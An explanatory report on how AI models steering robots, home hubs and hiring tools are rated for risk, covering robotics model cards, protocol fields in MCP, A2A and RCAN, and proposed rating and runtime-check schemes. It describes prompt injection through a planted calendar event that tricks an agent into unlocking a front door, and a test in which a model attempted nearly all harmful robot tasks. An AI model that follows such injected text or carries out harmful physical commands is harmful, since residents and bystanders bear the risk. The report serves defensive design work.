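Google DeepMind builds models for robots, so it has to be more explicit about what it leaves to others. Its Gemini Robotics family includes a vision-language-action model that chooses movements, a smaller version that runs on the robot, and the planning model Gemini Robotics ER.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* (2025) advises robot makers to connect the onboard model to two other safety systems. The first is an embodied reasoning (ER) model, which assesses whether an action makes sense in the circumstances. The company calls this semantic safety. For example, the ER model might recognise that a robot shouldn't put a kettle of boiling water at the edge of a table where a child is sitting. The second system sits below the onboard model and consists of controllers made for the particular hardware, which prevent collisions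 and regulate force.

The robot maker has to supply that lowest layer. R&D World explains that an ER model doesn't control the motors. The model might identify the handle as the place to grip a mug and plan the path of the robot's hand, and the maker's control system then carries out the movement. This division seems right, since Google DeepMind can't know how quickly another company's robot arm brakes.

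Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says the models can also detect people entering the robot's working area and are designed to stop, but that this is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Because the feature is experimental and not certified, the warehouse robot would still need a local scanner.

Google DeepMind offers ER 2, its newest planning model, through the ordinary Gemini API. It also has a waitlist for people who want to test its robot models, which asks for a few details. It warns them that it hasn't tested the models on every make of robot and that they are responsible for using the models and the equipment safely. An ordinary API account can be open to anyone with a payment card, whether they plan to control a toy or a forklift. A waitlist lets the developer ask about the robot's weight, force and local limits before granting access.

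In the model card for ER 2, Google DeepMind (2026) refers readers to the card for Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, for known limitations and acceptable use. A robot maker who wants to know the planner's typical mistakes around people therefore has to start with a document about a model that most customers use for text and code. Google DeepMind does publish separate safety results for ER 2, and it has introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark for how safely several AI systems control a robot together.

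The card for the onboard model, Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, is more specific. Google DeepMind (2026) intends the model as a core component for two-armed robots and reports that it is competitive with larger models on tasks like those in its training. It performs less well on unfamiliar tasks and on robots with many joints.

The remote and onboard versions also differ in who can oversee them. Google can monitor requests to a remote model, replace the model or block an account. If the model runs on the robot, the company may never receive the camera images and can't simply switch the model off. But the robot's owner doesn't have to worry that a change in the data centre will make the robot behave differently.

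The recommended combination pairs an onboard model with an ER model. If the ER model runs in the cloud and the connection fails, the robot can still move and its controllers still limit force, but it loses the layer that checks whether an instruction is sensible. The robot maker has to decide whether the robot should then stop, finish the current task or accept only a few simple commands.

The Frontier Safety Framework's main assessment probably doesn't cover the onboard model. Google DeepMind defines a frontier model partly by general reasoning and agentic capabilities that come near or exceed those of its other models, and a model specialised in moving two arms probably doesn't meet that definition. The company may still apply a lighter check to such models. By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control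 at length for a general-purpose model with no body.

### What a developer can see from the data centre

A developer receives little beyond what the customer's software sends to the model. For the warehouse robot, the developer would receive roughly the following if the customer volunteered nothing else.

| Information | Can the developer see it? |
|---|---|
| Instructions and camera images | Yes, at least while the model processes them |
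| The tools the model can use | Yes, as the customer describes them |
| The account that pays | Yes, but someone else may be using it |
| Number of requests | Yes, but not reliably the number of robots |
| People near the robot | Only those in the camera images |
| The robot's weight and force | No |
| The speed cap and the bumper | No |
| Whether the robot carried out a command | Only if later images or messages show it |

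The yes answers depend on how much data the developer keeps. Many companies want zero data retention, which means the developer doesn't store their requests or the model's answers. This protects trade secrets and personal data, but it makes misuse harder to notice, because a request may look harmless until someone compares it with earlier ones. Anthropic notes in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) that thieves have used login credentials stolen from business customers. Such theft is hard to detect without monitoring the traffic for unusual behaviour.

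Anthropic proposes storing the data in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls and checking it for misuse there. It developed this approach with more than 100 customers, including some in manufacturing and healthcare, and planned to introduce it in stages from autumn 2026. If it works, a thief who took over a warehouse's account and sent the robots unusual instructions would be easier to catch. But even a complete record of the requests would not show how hard a robot's arm can push. Monitoring also costs money. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing required.

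Some deployments look the same from the data centre even though their risks are very different. Suppose two customers each describe a tool that moves a vehicle to a point on a map, but one vehicle is a plastic toy and the other is a two-tonne forklift. If their requests contain only coordinates, any safeguard that depends on the requests will treat them alike. Camera images would help, but they may come from a simulator, as they did in many of the robot tests described earlier. A developer that blocked every account whose robot hit a simulated person would block a lot of safety research.

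The customer could tell the developer what the machine is. This would take little effort, but the developer would have to trust the customer's description, since it would have no easy way to check the forklift's weight.

### The three cases under Google's policies

Suppose Google supplies the remote model in all three constructed cases. The home hub and the recruiter's add-on use the same general-purpose Gemini model, and the warehouse robot uses a Gemini Robotics model in a data centre.

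Google would carry out one assessment under the Frontier Safety Framework, and its result would apply to both the hub and the add-on. The safeguards would make it harder to use either product to plan a cyberattack, but they would not address the risk that the model undervalues applicants who have taken a career break or opens the door to the wrong person.

The Prohibited Use Policy treats the two products differently. It lists hiring among its examples, so the employer may not let the agent reject applicants without human supervision. The recruiter who picks people from the ranking supervises the agent in a sense, but may never open the applications at the bottom. Google could in principle detect this use, because the requests contain the applications and the instruction to rank them. It would have more trouble finding out what the recruiter does with the ranking.

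Opening a front door and heating a bedroom don't resemble any of the policy's examples, so the hub's maker would probably have no duty to add human review. Google might see that the model has a tool for unlocking a door. Its report on Gemini 4 Argon describes monitoring after launch and action against accounts. But blocking accounts is a remedy for misuse by customers, and a customer hasn't misused the model if the hub unlocks the door for a stranger because the model misunderstood a calendar entry.

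The warehouse robot is the most physically dangerous of the three, yet its model is the least likely to reach one of the framework's capability levels. But its manufacturer would get the most specific advice, covering hardware controllers, semantic safety and the limits of person detection. The robot's safety would depend on how well the manufacturer followed that advice, and Google DeepMind would not normally inspect the result.

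### One rating for a chat window and a warehouse

The main advantage of rating the model is that the rating reflects what the model can do, even if the device is weak. Once OpenAI classified Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, it had to apply stronger safeguards to the model, whether a customer reached it from a powerful workstation or from a home hub with a cheap processor. Developers also assess a substantially more capable model before they release it. They may therefore examine a replacement model thoroughly, at least for the dangers their policies list, even if the switch would leave a product's class under the AI Act unchanged.

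But a high rating leads to safeguards only against the harm the developer rated. In the RoboHarm test, GPT-6 Astra attempted nearly all the harmful tasks. Safeguards against hacking were never meant to prevent that. A small, careless model can also fall below all of a developer's thresholds, just as it can fall below the EU's threshold for training compute.

The thresholds are also far above the harm that most machines could do. For the forty warehouse robots to cause what OpenAI calls severe harm through injuries alone, each would have to kill or gravely injure 50 people, for a total of 2,000. A fault that opened 10,000 front doors at once might come closer, but none of OpenAI's three capability areas covers a model that makes this kind of mistake.

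The companies can fairly reply that they designed these frameworks for catastrophes, and that a robot's maker is better placed to prevent injuries such as a crushed foot. OpenAI can't visit every warehouse that uses its models. If developers tried to assess each device, they would either rely on customers' descriptions or restrict access to a few large firms. This is a good argument for leaving speed caps and bumpers to the maker, but a less convincing one for leaving the maker to test the model's behavior, such as how often it misjudges a distance or follows a dangerous instruction. The developer could test this once and give the results to every customer. Google DeepMind's safety tests for its robot models show that a developer can do at least part of this testing.

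A maker that relies on a developer's framework must also accept that the developer largely judges its own compliance. frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the latest version of DeepMind's framework an improvement but criticises its reliance on internal judgement and its limited accountability to outsiders. Anthropic plans outside reviews of its risk reports but requires them only in certain cases. The frameworks are voluntary, except for the parts that laws now require, and they change quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, while a warehouse robot may stay in service for ten years.

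## What do agent protocols reveal about the model and the device?

The developer of a remote model rarely learns how heavy a customer's robot arm is, and the owner of a home hub rarely learns that the model behind it has changed. Both facts could be sent with the commands if the messages had a place for them. A protocol is a shared set of rules for which messages a program can send, what they must contain and what they may leave out. It therefore limits any automatic risk check (a program that decides without a person whether to allow a command), because the check can use only the facts in the messages and any that someone entered beforehand.

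The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects a model to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A) connects one AI agent to another. Both include a lot of information about what a tool or an agent offers, but almost none about which model is being used. RCAN, a much smaller project for robots, does record the model.

### Opening a door through MCP

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) dates from November 2024, and its current version is from 28 July 2026. The protocol's blog gives 30 March 2027 as the target date for the next version.

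In Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the *host* is the program that works with the model. It keeps the conversation, manages permissions and runs one or more *clients*. Each client exchanges messages with exactly one *server*, which offers the tools. These names can mislead, because if the home hub used MCP, the small box in the hallway could be the server, and the client would run in the data centre alongside the model.

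Suppose a resident says, "Let the plumber in." Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) sets out the messages involved. The client requests the hub's list of tools, and the host passes their descriptions to the model. The model picks a tool and fills in its inputs. The client sends a call with the tool's name and those inputs to the hub, which carries out the command and returns a result. If the call fails because an input is out of range, the result should give the reason so that the model can correct the input and try again.

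An invented entry for the hub's unlocking tool might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "unlock_front_door",
  "description": "Unlocks the front door, then locks it again.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "seconds": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 5, "maximum": 60 }
    },
    "required": ["seconds"]
  },
  "annotations": {
    "readOnlyHint": false,
    "destructiveHint": false,
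    "idempotentHint": false,
    "openWorldHint": false
  }
}
```

The input schema, which describes the values the tool accepts, limits the time to between 5 and 60 seconds. MCP requires servers to validate all inputs, so the hub has to reject a request for 600 seconds. The range is therefore a local limit if the remote model can't change the hub's program, but the entry has no field for who can change that program. It also has no field for danger, so a program that checks the entry would have to infer from the words "front door" that a mistake could let a stranger in.

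If the hub's maker adds or removes a tool, the hub should notify every client that has subscribed to such notices. MCP has no matching notice from client to hub, so the operator can replace the model without notifying the hub.

### Four labels and their limits

The annotations at the end of the entry are MCP's nearest equivalent to a risk rating. A March post from the protocol's maintainers (Model Context Protocol, 2026) explains the four annotations and the values clients should assume when one is missing.

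| Label | Meaning if true | Assumed if missing | Unlocking the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing | False | False |
| Destructive | The tool may destroy something, not just add to it | True | Arguably false |
| Idempotent (repeatable) | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False | False, because a second call keeps the door open longer |
| Open-world | The tool deals with unpredictable outside parties | True | False |

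The values assumed when a label is missing are cautious, so an accurate label can lead to fewer warnings than no label. Unlocking a door destroys nothing, so the hub's maker can truthfully mark the tool as non-destructive. A client that warns users only about destructive tools will then unlock the door without a warning. The recruiter's add-on has the same problem, because filing a ranking is a small, non-destructive change to a database.

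The repeatable label matters more for a heater than for a web search. Under the July revision, a client that loses its connection before the result arrives has to resend the command as a new request, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). A command to set the bedroom to 20 degrees is safe to repeat, but a command to raise the temperature by 2 degrees could raise it by 4 if it runs twice. MCP does not directly enforce safe repetition, according to US National Security Agency guidance quoted in TinyFish's *The protocol learned to stop and ask*, so the hub's maker has to design for it.

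Servers write their own labels, so a server can mark a tool as read-only and still delete the user's files. The specification therefore requires clients to treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. When contributors first discussed the labels, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, wondered how a client could use information it can't trust. The compromise was to call every label a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it. A company that makes both the hub and the host has good reason to trust the hub's labels. A company whose assistant connects to someone else's hub has less reason to, although the maintainers report that most clients treat a server as trusted once the user has installed it.

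Even accurate labels describe only one tool at a time. The maintainers mention researchers who put malicious text in a Google Calendar event and attacked an agent that could both read the calendar and run code. The danger in the home hub likewise comes from giving its model access to both a calendar and a lock. A client could use the open-world label to identify the calendar as a source of text from outsiders and then require approval before the next unlocking, but the client's developer has to build that rule.

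A group led by GitHub and OpenAI staff has been reviewing proposals for richer labels since April 2026. Its first list includes drafts on trust and sensitivity, checks before a call, and preferences about models, according to Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*. The group can only make recommendations, and MCP still has no label for physical harm.

### What the hub receives about the caller

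Every MCP request must include the protocol version and the client's capabilities. It should also include the client program's name and version, but Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) warns that the protocol doesn't verify these and that nobody should rely on them for security decisions. The name and version also describe the software around the model, not the model. A program called HomeHelper 4.2 could keep its name and version number when its maker replaces the language model inside.

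The specification recommends that a person should always be able to refuse a tool call. However, a call has no standard field for whether anyone approved it, so the hub can't distinguish a command that a resident confirmed from one that the host let through automatically. The hub can ask for confirmation by replying that it needs more input and waiting for the client to repeat the call with an answer. But the client also supplies that answer, so the hub can't verify that it came from a person.

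MCP's authorisation rules provide firmer evidence. They are optional, and cover connections that use HTTP, the web's ordinary protocol. The procedure in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) would work like this for the hub:

1. The client sends a request without an access token (a digital pass), and the hub rejects it and indicates where to get one.
2. The client directs the resident to a login service, where the resident approves the access.
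3. The login service issues a token for this hub, and the client attaches it to every request.
4. The hub checks each time that the token is valid and that the login service issued it for this hub.

A token can limit a program to certain *scopes*, such as reading the lock's status but not opening it, and the hub enforces that limit. The hub can even leave the unlocking tool off its list when the token doesn't permit unlocking, so the model never receives the tool's description. But the token only proves that someone gave a program access. It isn't tied to a model, so it keeps working after the operator replaces the model.

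### The one reply that names a model

An MCP server can use a feature called *sampling* to request work from a model on the client's side. Suppose the hub has recorded a long list of heater faults and needs a plain summary for the resident. When the client calls the hub, the hub responds by requesting the summary. The client should show the request to the user, run the model, let the user review the text, and repeat the original call with the text attached. According to Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2026), the reply includes the name of the model that wrote it.

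This is the only standard reply in MCP that names a model, but it is weak evidence. The client fills in the name, and the model that summarised the faults may not be the one that decides when to open the door. The hub can suggest a model, but the client makes the final choice.

The reply will probably disappear as well, because MCP's maintainers deprecated sampling in July 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging* attributes this to low adoption, complexity, and the risk that attackers use sampling to plant instructions or extract data. Any version released on or after 28 July 2027 may drop sampling, and the current schedule puts the first such version in September 2027 at the earliest. A server that needs a model should instead contact a model provider directly. The hub's maker would still not know which model is calling the hub, because a direct connection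 identifies only the model that the hub itself calls.

### Agent2Agent keeps the model out of sight

A2A lets an agent with its own model and tools take requests from another agent. For example, a courier company's agent could contact the family's home agent over A2A to arrange for a parcel to be left inside the hall, and the home agent could then call the hub's unlocking tool over MCP.

The courier's agent starts by reading the home agent's *agent card*, a file at a standard web address. specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists the required fields as the agent's name, description and version, the addresses and message formats for reaching it, its technical capabilities, the kinds of input and output it handles, and its skills. Each skill has an identifier, a name, a description and tags. The home agent's card might list a skill called "accept deliveries", with the tags "parcel" and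 "door".

A card can also name the agent's provider, specify how callers must authenticate themselves, and carry a digital signature, but all three are optional. Agentic Portal's *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0* lists a method for checking signatures among the features of the current major version. The courier's agent can use a valid signature to confirm who signed the card and that nobody has altered it since, but not to confirm that the home agent handles deliveries carefully.

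The version number on the card may not change when a developer replaces the model. specification.website advises raising the number after a change to a skill's identifier, an address or a capability, and replacing the model changes none of these.

A2A deliberately hides an agent's internals. An early version of its specification, 0.2.1, describes agents as "potentially opaque" and aims to let them cooperate without access to each other's internal state. This lets companies connect their agents without revealing their instructions, data or choice of supplier, and the courier doesn't have to understand how every household's agent works. But it also hides the model, so the decision to open a front door can involve two models, neither of them identified to the other side.

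### RCAN, a proposal for robots

The *EU AI Act Compliance Mapping* (2026) for the Robot Communication and Addressing Network (RCAN) describes version 1.1 of the protocol, as of March 2026. For every command, the robot's log records who or what issued it, the robot's address, the time and the outcome. If an AI model issued the command, the log also records the model's provider and identifier, its confidence in the command and how long it took to compute the command. An operator can block commands whose confidence is below a threshold and require an authorised person's approval for certain types of action. A company that leases a robot can control it but can't change its safety settings.

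MCP and A2A lack a record of the model. If the forty warehouse robots used RCAN and logged each action chunk as one command, they would produce 288,000 records an hour. After an accident, an investigator could search those records to find when the model's identifier changed.

The other safeguards need more caution. A confidence threshold protects people only if the model is less confident when it is wrong, and a careless model may not be. According to the mapping, the AI agent cannot bypass the approval step, but this is true only if the robot accepts commands by no other route. The log is designed to reveal later tampering, but it doesn't prove that the operator's software recorded the right model.

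RCAN appears to be a very small project. The mapping gives two contacts, a website and a code repository that belongs to the account continuonai. It lists one working implementation, OpenCastor, which comes from another account, craigm26, and runs on small computers such as the Raspberry Pi 5. It doesn't list any robot manufacturer that uses the protocol. RCAN is therefore useful as an example of what a robot protocol could record, but not as evidence of what the industry does.

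The mapping's legal claims are also unreliable. It classifies robots as high-risk under point 3 of the AI Act's Annex III, which covers education. It also gives an outdated start date for the high-risk rules, 2 August 2026.

### Seven facts, three protocols

The table shows which facts each protocol carries in a standard field. "Unverified" means the sender states the fact and the protocol doesn't check whether it is true. The RCAN column follows the project's own mapping.

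| Fact | MCP | A2A | RCAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's identity and version | Name only, in sampling replies (deprecated, unverified) | None; the version of the whole agent (unverified) | Provider and identifier in each record (unverified) |
| Risk tier | None; four labels (optional, unverified) | None | None; the operator lists actions that need approval |
| Physical hazard | Free text only (unverified) | Free text only (unverified) | None |
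| Local limits | Range of accepted values (optional, unverified) | Free text only (unverified) | A safety-stop setting and a limit on response time |
| Notice of a model change | None; notices cover tools (optional) | None | None; a reader can compare records |
| Fleet size | None | None | None |
| Responsible party | None; the software's name (optional, unverified) | Provider (optional; an optional signature can support it) | The account that gave the command, and its role |

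All three protocols are better suited to commands such as "unlock the door" than to a stream of 30 movements a second. The warehouse robot's action chunks would more likely travel over a separate connection, so a risk check built on MCP might receive only the plan for the next few boxes, or nothing.

### Should protocols carry risk information?

Protocols exist to let products from different companies work together, and there are good reasons to keep regulation out of them. The Model Context Protocol specification "aims to remain minimal and focused", because each added feature burdens every client and server. A field for the risk tier would be especially unsuitable. Under the AI Act, the same document-reading tool could belong to a high-risk system at a recruitment agency and to an unregulated one in a library. Legislators also change the rules, as RCAN's outdated deadline shows. A field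 that senders can fill in however they like may do harm if people believe it. An attacker who learns which model runs a deployment can also choose tricks that work on that model.

The case for more fields rests on facts rather than legal classes. The Agentic AI Foundation, which promotes open standards for agents, points out that a company may have to explain which model its agent ran on and which policy allowed an action. It argues that a shared record format would preserve this evidence when the company changes suppliers. A shared method of identification could also help a tool identify the calling agent and the organisation responsible for it. The foundation concedes that following an open specification doesn't by itself prove legal compliance.

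MCP's maintainers have a useful test for new labels. If a label is valuable only when it is true, it is a contract rather than a hint, and it belongs in the authorisation layer, the connection or the running system. By this test, the model's identity and the responsible organisation shouldn't be labels, since the operators with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to misstate them. They would fit better in the access token, which the hub already has to check. The login service would need to confirm both facts before issuing a token, perhaps with a certificate from the model's supplier. Tokens would also have to expire quickly, so that a change of model soon requires a new token. This would take money and effort, but it would be far less demanding for a protocol than a legal classification.

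The additions could be optional. MCP allows extensions, and in November 2026 its maintainers published a draft extension for file transfers that clients and servers are free to ignore. An MCP server must reject a request if the client hasn't declared a capability that the request requires, so a hub could turn away any caller that doesn't support the extension for identifying models. But it would then work with fewer assistants, and makers compete partly on compatibility. Many servers don't even supply the four existing labels, so voluntary adoption would probably be slow unless large customers or regulators asked for it.

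The physical hazard and the local limits are facts about the device that seldom change, so the maker could add them to the tool's entry for trusted clients. The size of the fleet fits poorly in either place, because one hub cannot count the others.

### A command to the home hub at three in the morning

Suppose the maker of a smart home hub adds an automatic risk check to it, and at 3 a.m. the hub receives a request to unlock the front door for 60 seconds. The request contains the tool's name, the number 60, a valid token and a program name that the hub can't verify. It doesn't contain a tier, and it would look the same if the operator had replaced the model the day before.

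The check does include the facts about the device, because the maker can program it to treat this tool as the one that opens the house. The host receives only a short description and mild labels. It receives no information about the heater's cut-out, because that safeguard isn't a tool and so isn't on the list.

The call also doesn't include what prompted the command. MCP is designed to keep the full conversation with the host, partly so that one server can't read what a user tells another. This prevents the lock's maker from reading the family's messages. But if a stranger's calendar invitation tricks the model into sending a command, the resulting call is identical to one that a resident asked for.

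The check also can't show whether the other 9,999 hubs are receiving the same command in the same minute. Whether the maker can detect this depends on where it runs the MCP server. MCP servers can also be remote services, so the maker could run a single server in its own data centre for every home, count the unlock commands and pause them if the number suddenly jumped. A separate server in each hub would still handle commands from inside the house if the maker's data centre failed, but it would receive only its own household's calls.

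If the token included a verified model identity, the check could at least detect that the model had been replaced that afternoon. It could then keep the door locked at night until the maker had tested the new model, while still letting the model control the heating. It would miss changes that leave the model's name the same, such as new instructions from the operator or a shorter record of the conversation. In the test with the G1 robot, shortening that record affected how often models broke the safety rules.

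## How could such deployments be classified better?

A home hub receives no information about the other hubs that its model controls, and the model's supplier may not know that the hub opens a front door. A better classification would combine facts about what each device does with facts about which other devices the same model controls. The table compares five ways of doing this.

| Design | What someone measures | Who supplies the facts | Error it corrects | Main cost |
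|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-part rating | The model's behaviour, and the worst change the endpoint can make | Model supplier and device maker | A device keeps its tier whichever model steers it | Testing each model on each type of device |
| Credit for local limits | Whether a limit withstands the worst commands | Device maker, checked by a laboratory | Well-protected devices carry needless duties | Laboratory tests, and site visits to repair a faulty limit |
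| Autonomy certificate | How much the agent involves its user | Agent's developer, checked by an outside body | A rating outlasts the model it describes | A new evaluation after each change |
| Runtime check | Each proposed action in light of earlier ones | Whoever runs the agent | Harmless-looking steps add up to harm | Extra software, and records full of sensitive data |
| Reassessment triggers | Changes of model and the number of devices | Model supplier and device maker | A rating goes out of date | Repeated tests and delayed updates |

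### Rating the model and the endpoint together

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) gives a reason to rate both the model and the devices it controls. How close an AI system gets to the upper limit of its capabilities depends partly on its affordances, such as the tools and permissions people give it. According to *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools for agents, the language model determines how prone an agent is to misbehave, and the agent's tools determine whether that misbehaviour causes harm.

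A simple version grades each half from 1 to 3. The endpoint gets a 1 if it can only cause a nuisance, a 2 if it can contribute to serious harm when something else also goes wrong (such as a burglar trying the door), and a 3 if it can seriously injure someone directly. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agents, recommends rating what a system can do instead of rating each tool, because many tools do much the same thing. A single rating for "can open the entrance to a home" would then cover a door lock, a garage door and an intercom.

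The model's grade should come from tests on the type of device it will control. The grade should reflect both what the model can do and how often it does something dangerous, so a weak, careless model can get the same grade as a strong one that strangers can easily mislead.

The next table applies three rules for combining invented grades. Under the product rule, a product of 1 or 2 puts the deployment in Tier 1, 3 or 4 puts it in Tier 2, and anything higher puts it in Tier 3. Under the severity-first rule, a deployment whose endpoint has grade 1 is always in Tier 1. If the endpoint has grade 2, the tier equals the model's grade. If the endpoint has grade 3, the deployment is in Tier 2 if the model has grade 1 and otherwise in Tier 3.

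| Deployment | Model | Endpoint | Higher of the two | Product | Severity first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp, leading language model | 3 | 1 | Tier 3 | 3, Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Home hub, fixed-phrase program | 1 | 2 | Tier 2 | 2, Tier 1 | Tier 1 |
| Home hub, language model | 3 | 2 | Tier 3 | 6, Tier 3 | Tier 3 |
| Warehouse robot, well-tested model | 1 | 3 | Tier 3 | 3, Tier 2 | Tier 2 |
| Warehouse robot, careless model | 3 | 3 | Tier 3 | 9, Tier 3 | Tier 3 |

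Harm requires both a dangerous command and a device that can carry it out, but taking the higher of the model and device grades puts a deployment in the top tier when only one of them is high. The lamp is in the top tier because of its model, while the robot stays there however good its model is.

Multiplying the grades accounts for both halves, but it gives the lamp and the well-tested robot the same score, although only the robot can break someone's leg. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, describe a similar problem, in which multiplying probability by severity can put extreme but unlikely harm in the lowest class. They argue that the AI Act implies a severity-first approach, in which regulators consider how bad the harm could be before its probability. This order also saves work, because language models don't have to be tested on devices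 that can do little harm, such as lamps.

Taking the highest score makes sense within the endpoint's half of the rating. In the sample profile of physical agents by Liu and colleagues, only four of the twelve dimensions (autonomy, action authority, blast radius and reversibility) score 3, and an average would hide them. An endpoint that can crush a hand should score 3 even if it stores no personal data.

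The recruiter's add-on is harder to grade because an unfair ranking and a broken arm can't be measured in the same unit. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking such harms by how seriously they interfere with people's rights, without putting a price on them. Legislators made this kind of judgement when they listed recruitment in Annex III. The grade should cover all the models that contribute to the ranking of candidates, as the Commission's whole-configuration rule does.

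With 20 models and 500 products, testing every combination would mean testing 10,000 pairs. Grading models and products separately would take only 520 grades, but a model's skill depends on the device's controller, as the robot tests showed. Grading each model on ten types of device would take 200 grades, plus 500 for the products, for a total of 700.

### Credit for limits that hold

A two-part rating would be too strict for a robot with reliable protection. The robot standard ISO 10218-1 suggests how to give credit for that protection, because it sorts robots into two classes without counting safety functions such as speed caps. A speed cap can fail, so it is less dependable than a motor that is too weak to hurt anyone.

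A rating could follow the same distinction. Physical weakness would count in full when an assessor sets the endpoint's grade. A safety function would lower the grade by one step at most, and only if it met four conditions:

- It prevents the harm that led to the grade.
- Nobody can change it through the remote model or the model's server.
- It works when the connection is down.
- An independent laboratory has tested it with the worst commands.

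For the last condition, the laboratory would bypass the model and send commands straight to the endpoint. It might order full speed toward a dummy, cut the connection while the arm is lifting a box, and try to raise the speed cap with the server's login.

Even a good safety function sometimes fails. ISO 13849-1, a standard for safety-related machine controls, grades these functions by their probability of a dangerous failure per hour. Performance level d, which is common for industrial robots, requires a probability below one in a million. Forty robots that each run 5,000 hours a year would have fewer than 0.2 such failures a year per function, but 4,000 robots could have almost 20. A failed speed cap can injure someone only when the model sends a command that the cap should have stopped. An error-prone model sends more of these commands, so a rating that gives credit for the cap should still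 count the model's grade.

With this credit, the warehouse robot's endpoint grade would drop from 3 to 2. The robot would still be in Tier 3 with the careless model, but would fall to Tier 1 with the well-tested one. Tier 1 seems too lenient for a machine that can crush a foot if its scanner fails, so an authority could make Tier 2 the minimum for any deployment that relies on this credit.

The home hub could earn credit by letting the remote model lock the door at any time but unlock it only after someone inside presses a button. The family could then no longer let a plumber in while they were out. The add-on would get no credit because its restriction doesn't make the ranking fair.

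If nobody can change a limit such as a speed cap remotely, a maker that found an error in it would have to send technicians to every robot. A separate update channel that only the maker could use would be cheaper, but the laboratory would have to test that channel too.

### Certificates for autonomy

Feng and colleagues define five levels of agent autonomy and propose *autonomy certificates*, which state the highest level at which an agent may operate. Each certificate covers a particular combination of model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer submits a working agent and an *autonomy case*, an argument with evidence that the agent acts at the stated level and no higher. An outside body, such as a government institute, a nonprofit or a company, then runs its own private tests. If the agent passes, the body issues a certificate that other developers and agents can read.

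A new model, tool or environment can invalidate the certificate. The developer must then repeat the procedure, though a minor update may take less time. This prevents an old rating from staying in force after the model changes, but it could be slow. If an operator replaced the model every eight weeks and each evaluation took three weeks, each new model would run uncertified for its first three weeks, unless the old one stayed in use during the tests.

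The certificate measures how much the agent involves its user, not how much harm it can do. A 5-kilogram robot and a 500-kilogram robot could both hold a level 4 certificate. Feng and colleagues also count other AI agents as possible users, so a robot that regularly consulted another model could get a certificate for low autonomy with no person involved. The issuing body would have to require a human user for dangerous machines.

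Feng and colleagues suggest that an autonomy case could form part of a safety case, a broader argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. That seems to be its best use. Evidence that an agent reliably stops and asks for help is relevant to the model's grade, but it can't replace tests of what the agent does between those requests.

### Judging actions in sequence

Some dangers depend on the order of an agent's actions. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a database and then emails someone outside the company. Each step is harmless alone, but together they may leak confidential data.

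Their proposal is a *Policy Engine*, software that checks each action before the agent carries it out. The organisation writes a set of policies, and each policy *j* is a function:

π*ⱼ*(*A*, *Pᵢ*, *s*\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

Here *A* is the agent with its registered details, *Pᵢ* is the list of steps it has completed, *s*\* is the action it proposes, and Σ is a shared record of relevant facts about all the organisation's agents. The result is the probability that the action would violate policy *j*. The same inputs always give the same result, so an auditor can reproduce every decision. The engine then combines the results into one score:

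*vᵢ* = 1 − ∏*ⱼ* (1 − π*ⱼ*)

Suppose the home hub's operator has three policies for unlocking the door. The first returns a score of 0.6 if the agent has read text written by an outsider and no resident has confirmed the command since. The second returns 0.3 at night. The third returns 0.8 if at least 100 other hubs have received the same command within a minute. A score below 0.5 allows the action, a score from 0.5 to 0.9 pauses it until a resident responds, and a higher score blocks it.

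| Proposed action at 3 a.m. | Outside text | Night | Many homes | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a calendar invitation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Carry out |
| Unlock the door | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.72 | Ask a resident |
| Unlock the door after a resident confirms | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.30 | Carry out |
| Unlock the door, with no confirmation, while 200 other hubs get the same command | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.94 | Block |

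Ordinary access control would return the same decision for all three unlocking commands, because it checks only who is acting and the type of action. The Policy Engine can distinguish them because it also checks what happened before and what is happening in other homes.

The combined score equals the probability of at least one violation only if the policies are independent. Two policies that react to the same calendar invitation would count it twice. Small concerns can also add up. For example, 20 policies that each return 0.05 give a combined score of 0.64. Kaptein and colleagues recommend letting new policies record their scores for a while before they can stop anything.

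Kaptein and Khan's paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Both work for Kyvvu, a company developing such an engine. The engine's scores currently indicate how serious a concern is and are not measured probabilities. Its shared record can also lag slightly when many agents act at once, so it might miss some violations. That would be a serious weakness if thousands of hubs received the same command in the same minute.

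The engine can prevent only the actions it can intercept. When another company runs the agent and shares only logs, the engine can only find violations afterwards. The hub's maker could intercept the unlocking command at the hub, but the agent reads the calendar elsewhere, and the usual protocols have no field for passing a record of that to the hub. The maker would therefore need help from the company that runs the agent.

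Blocking can also be unsafe. Kaptein and colleagues argue that if the engine fails, it should block everything wherever regulation requires guarantees. For the home hub, this would keep the door locked but could leave the heating off. A device that affects people physically needs a separate fallback for each action, such as keeping the heater at its last safe setting.

Like the agent protocols, the method suits single commands better than a stream of robot movements. A policy can easily stop the recruiter's agent from filing a ranking once the agent has opened a field with the applicants' ages, but policies are hard to apply to a list of joint angles.

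### When to assess a deployment again

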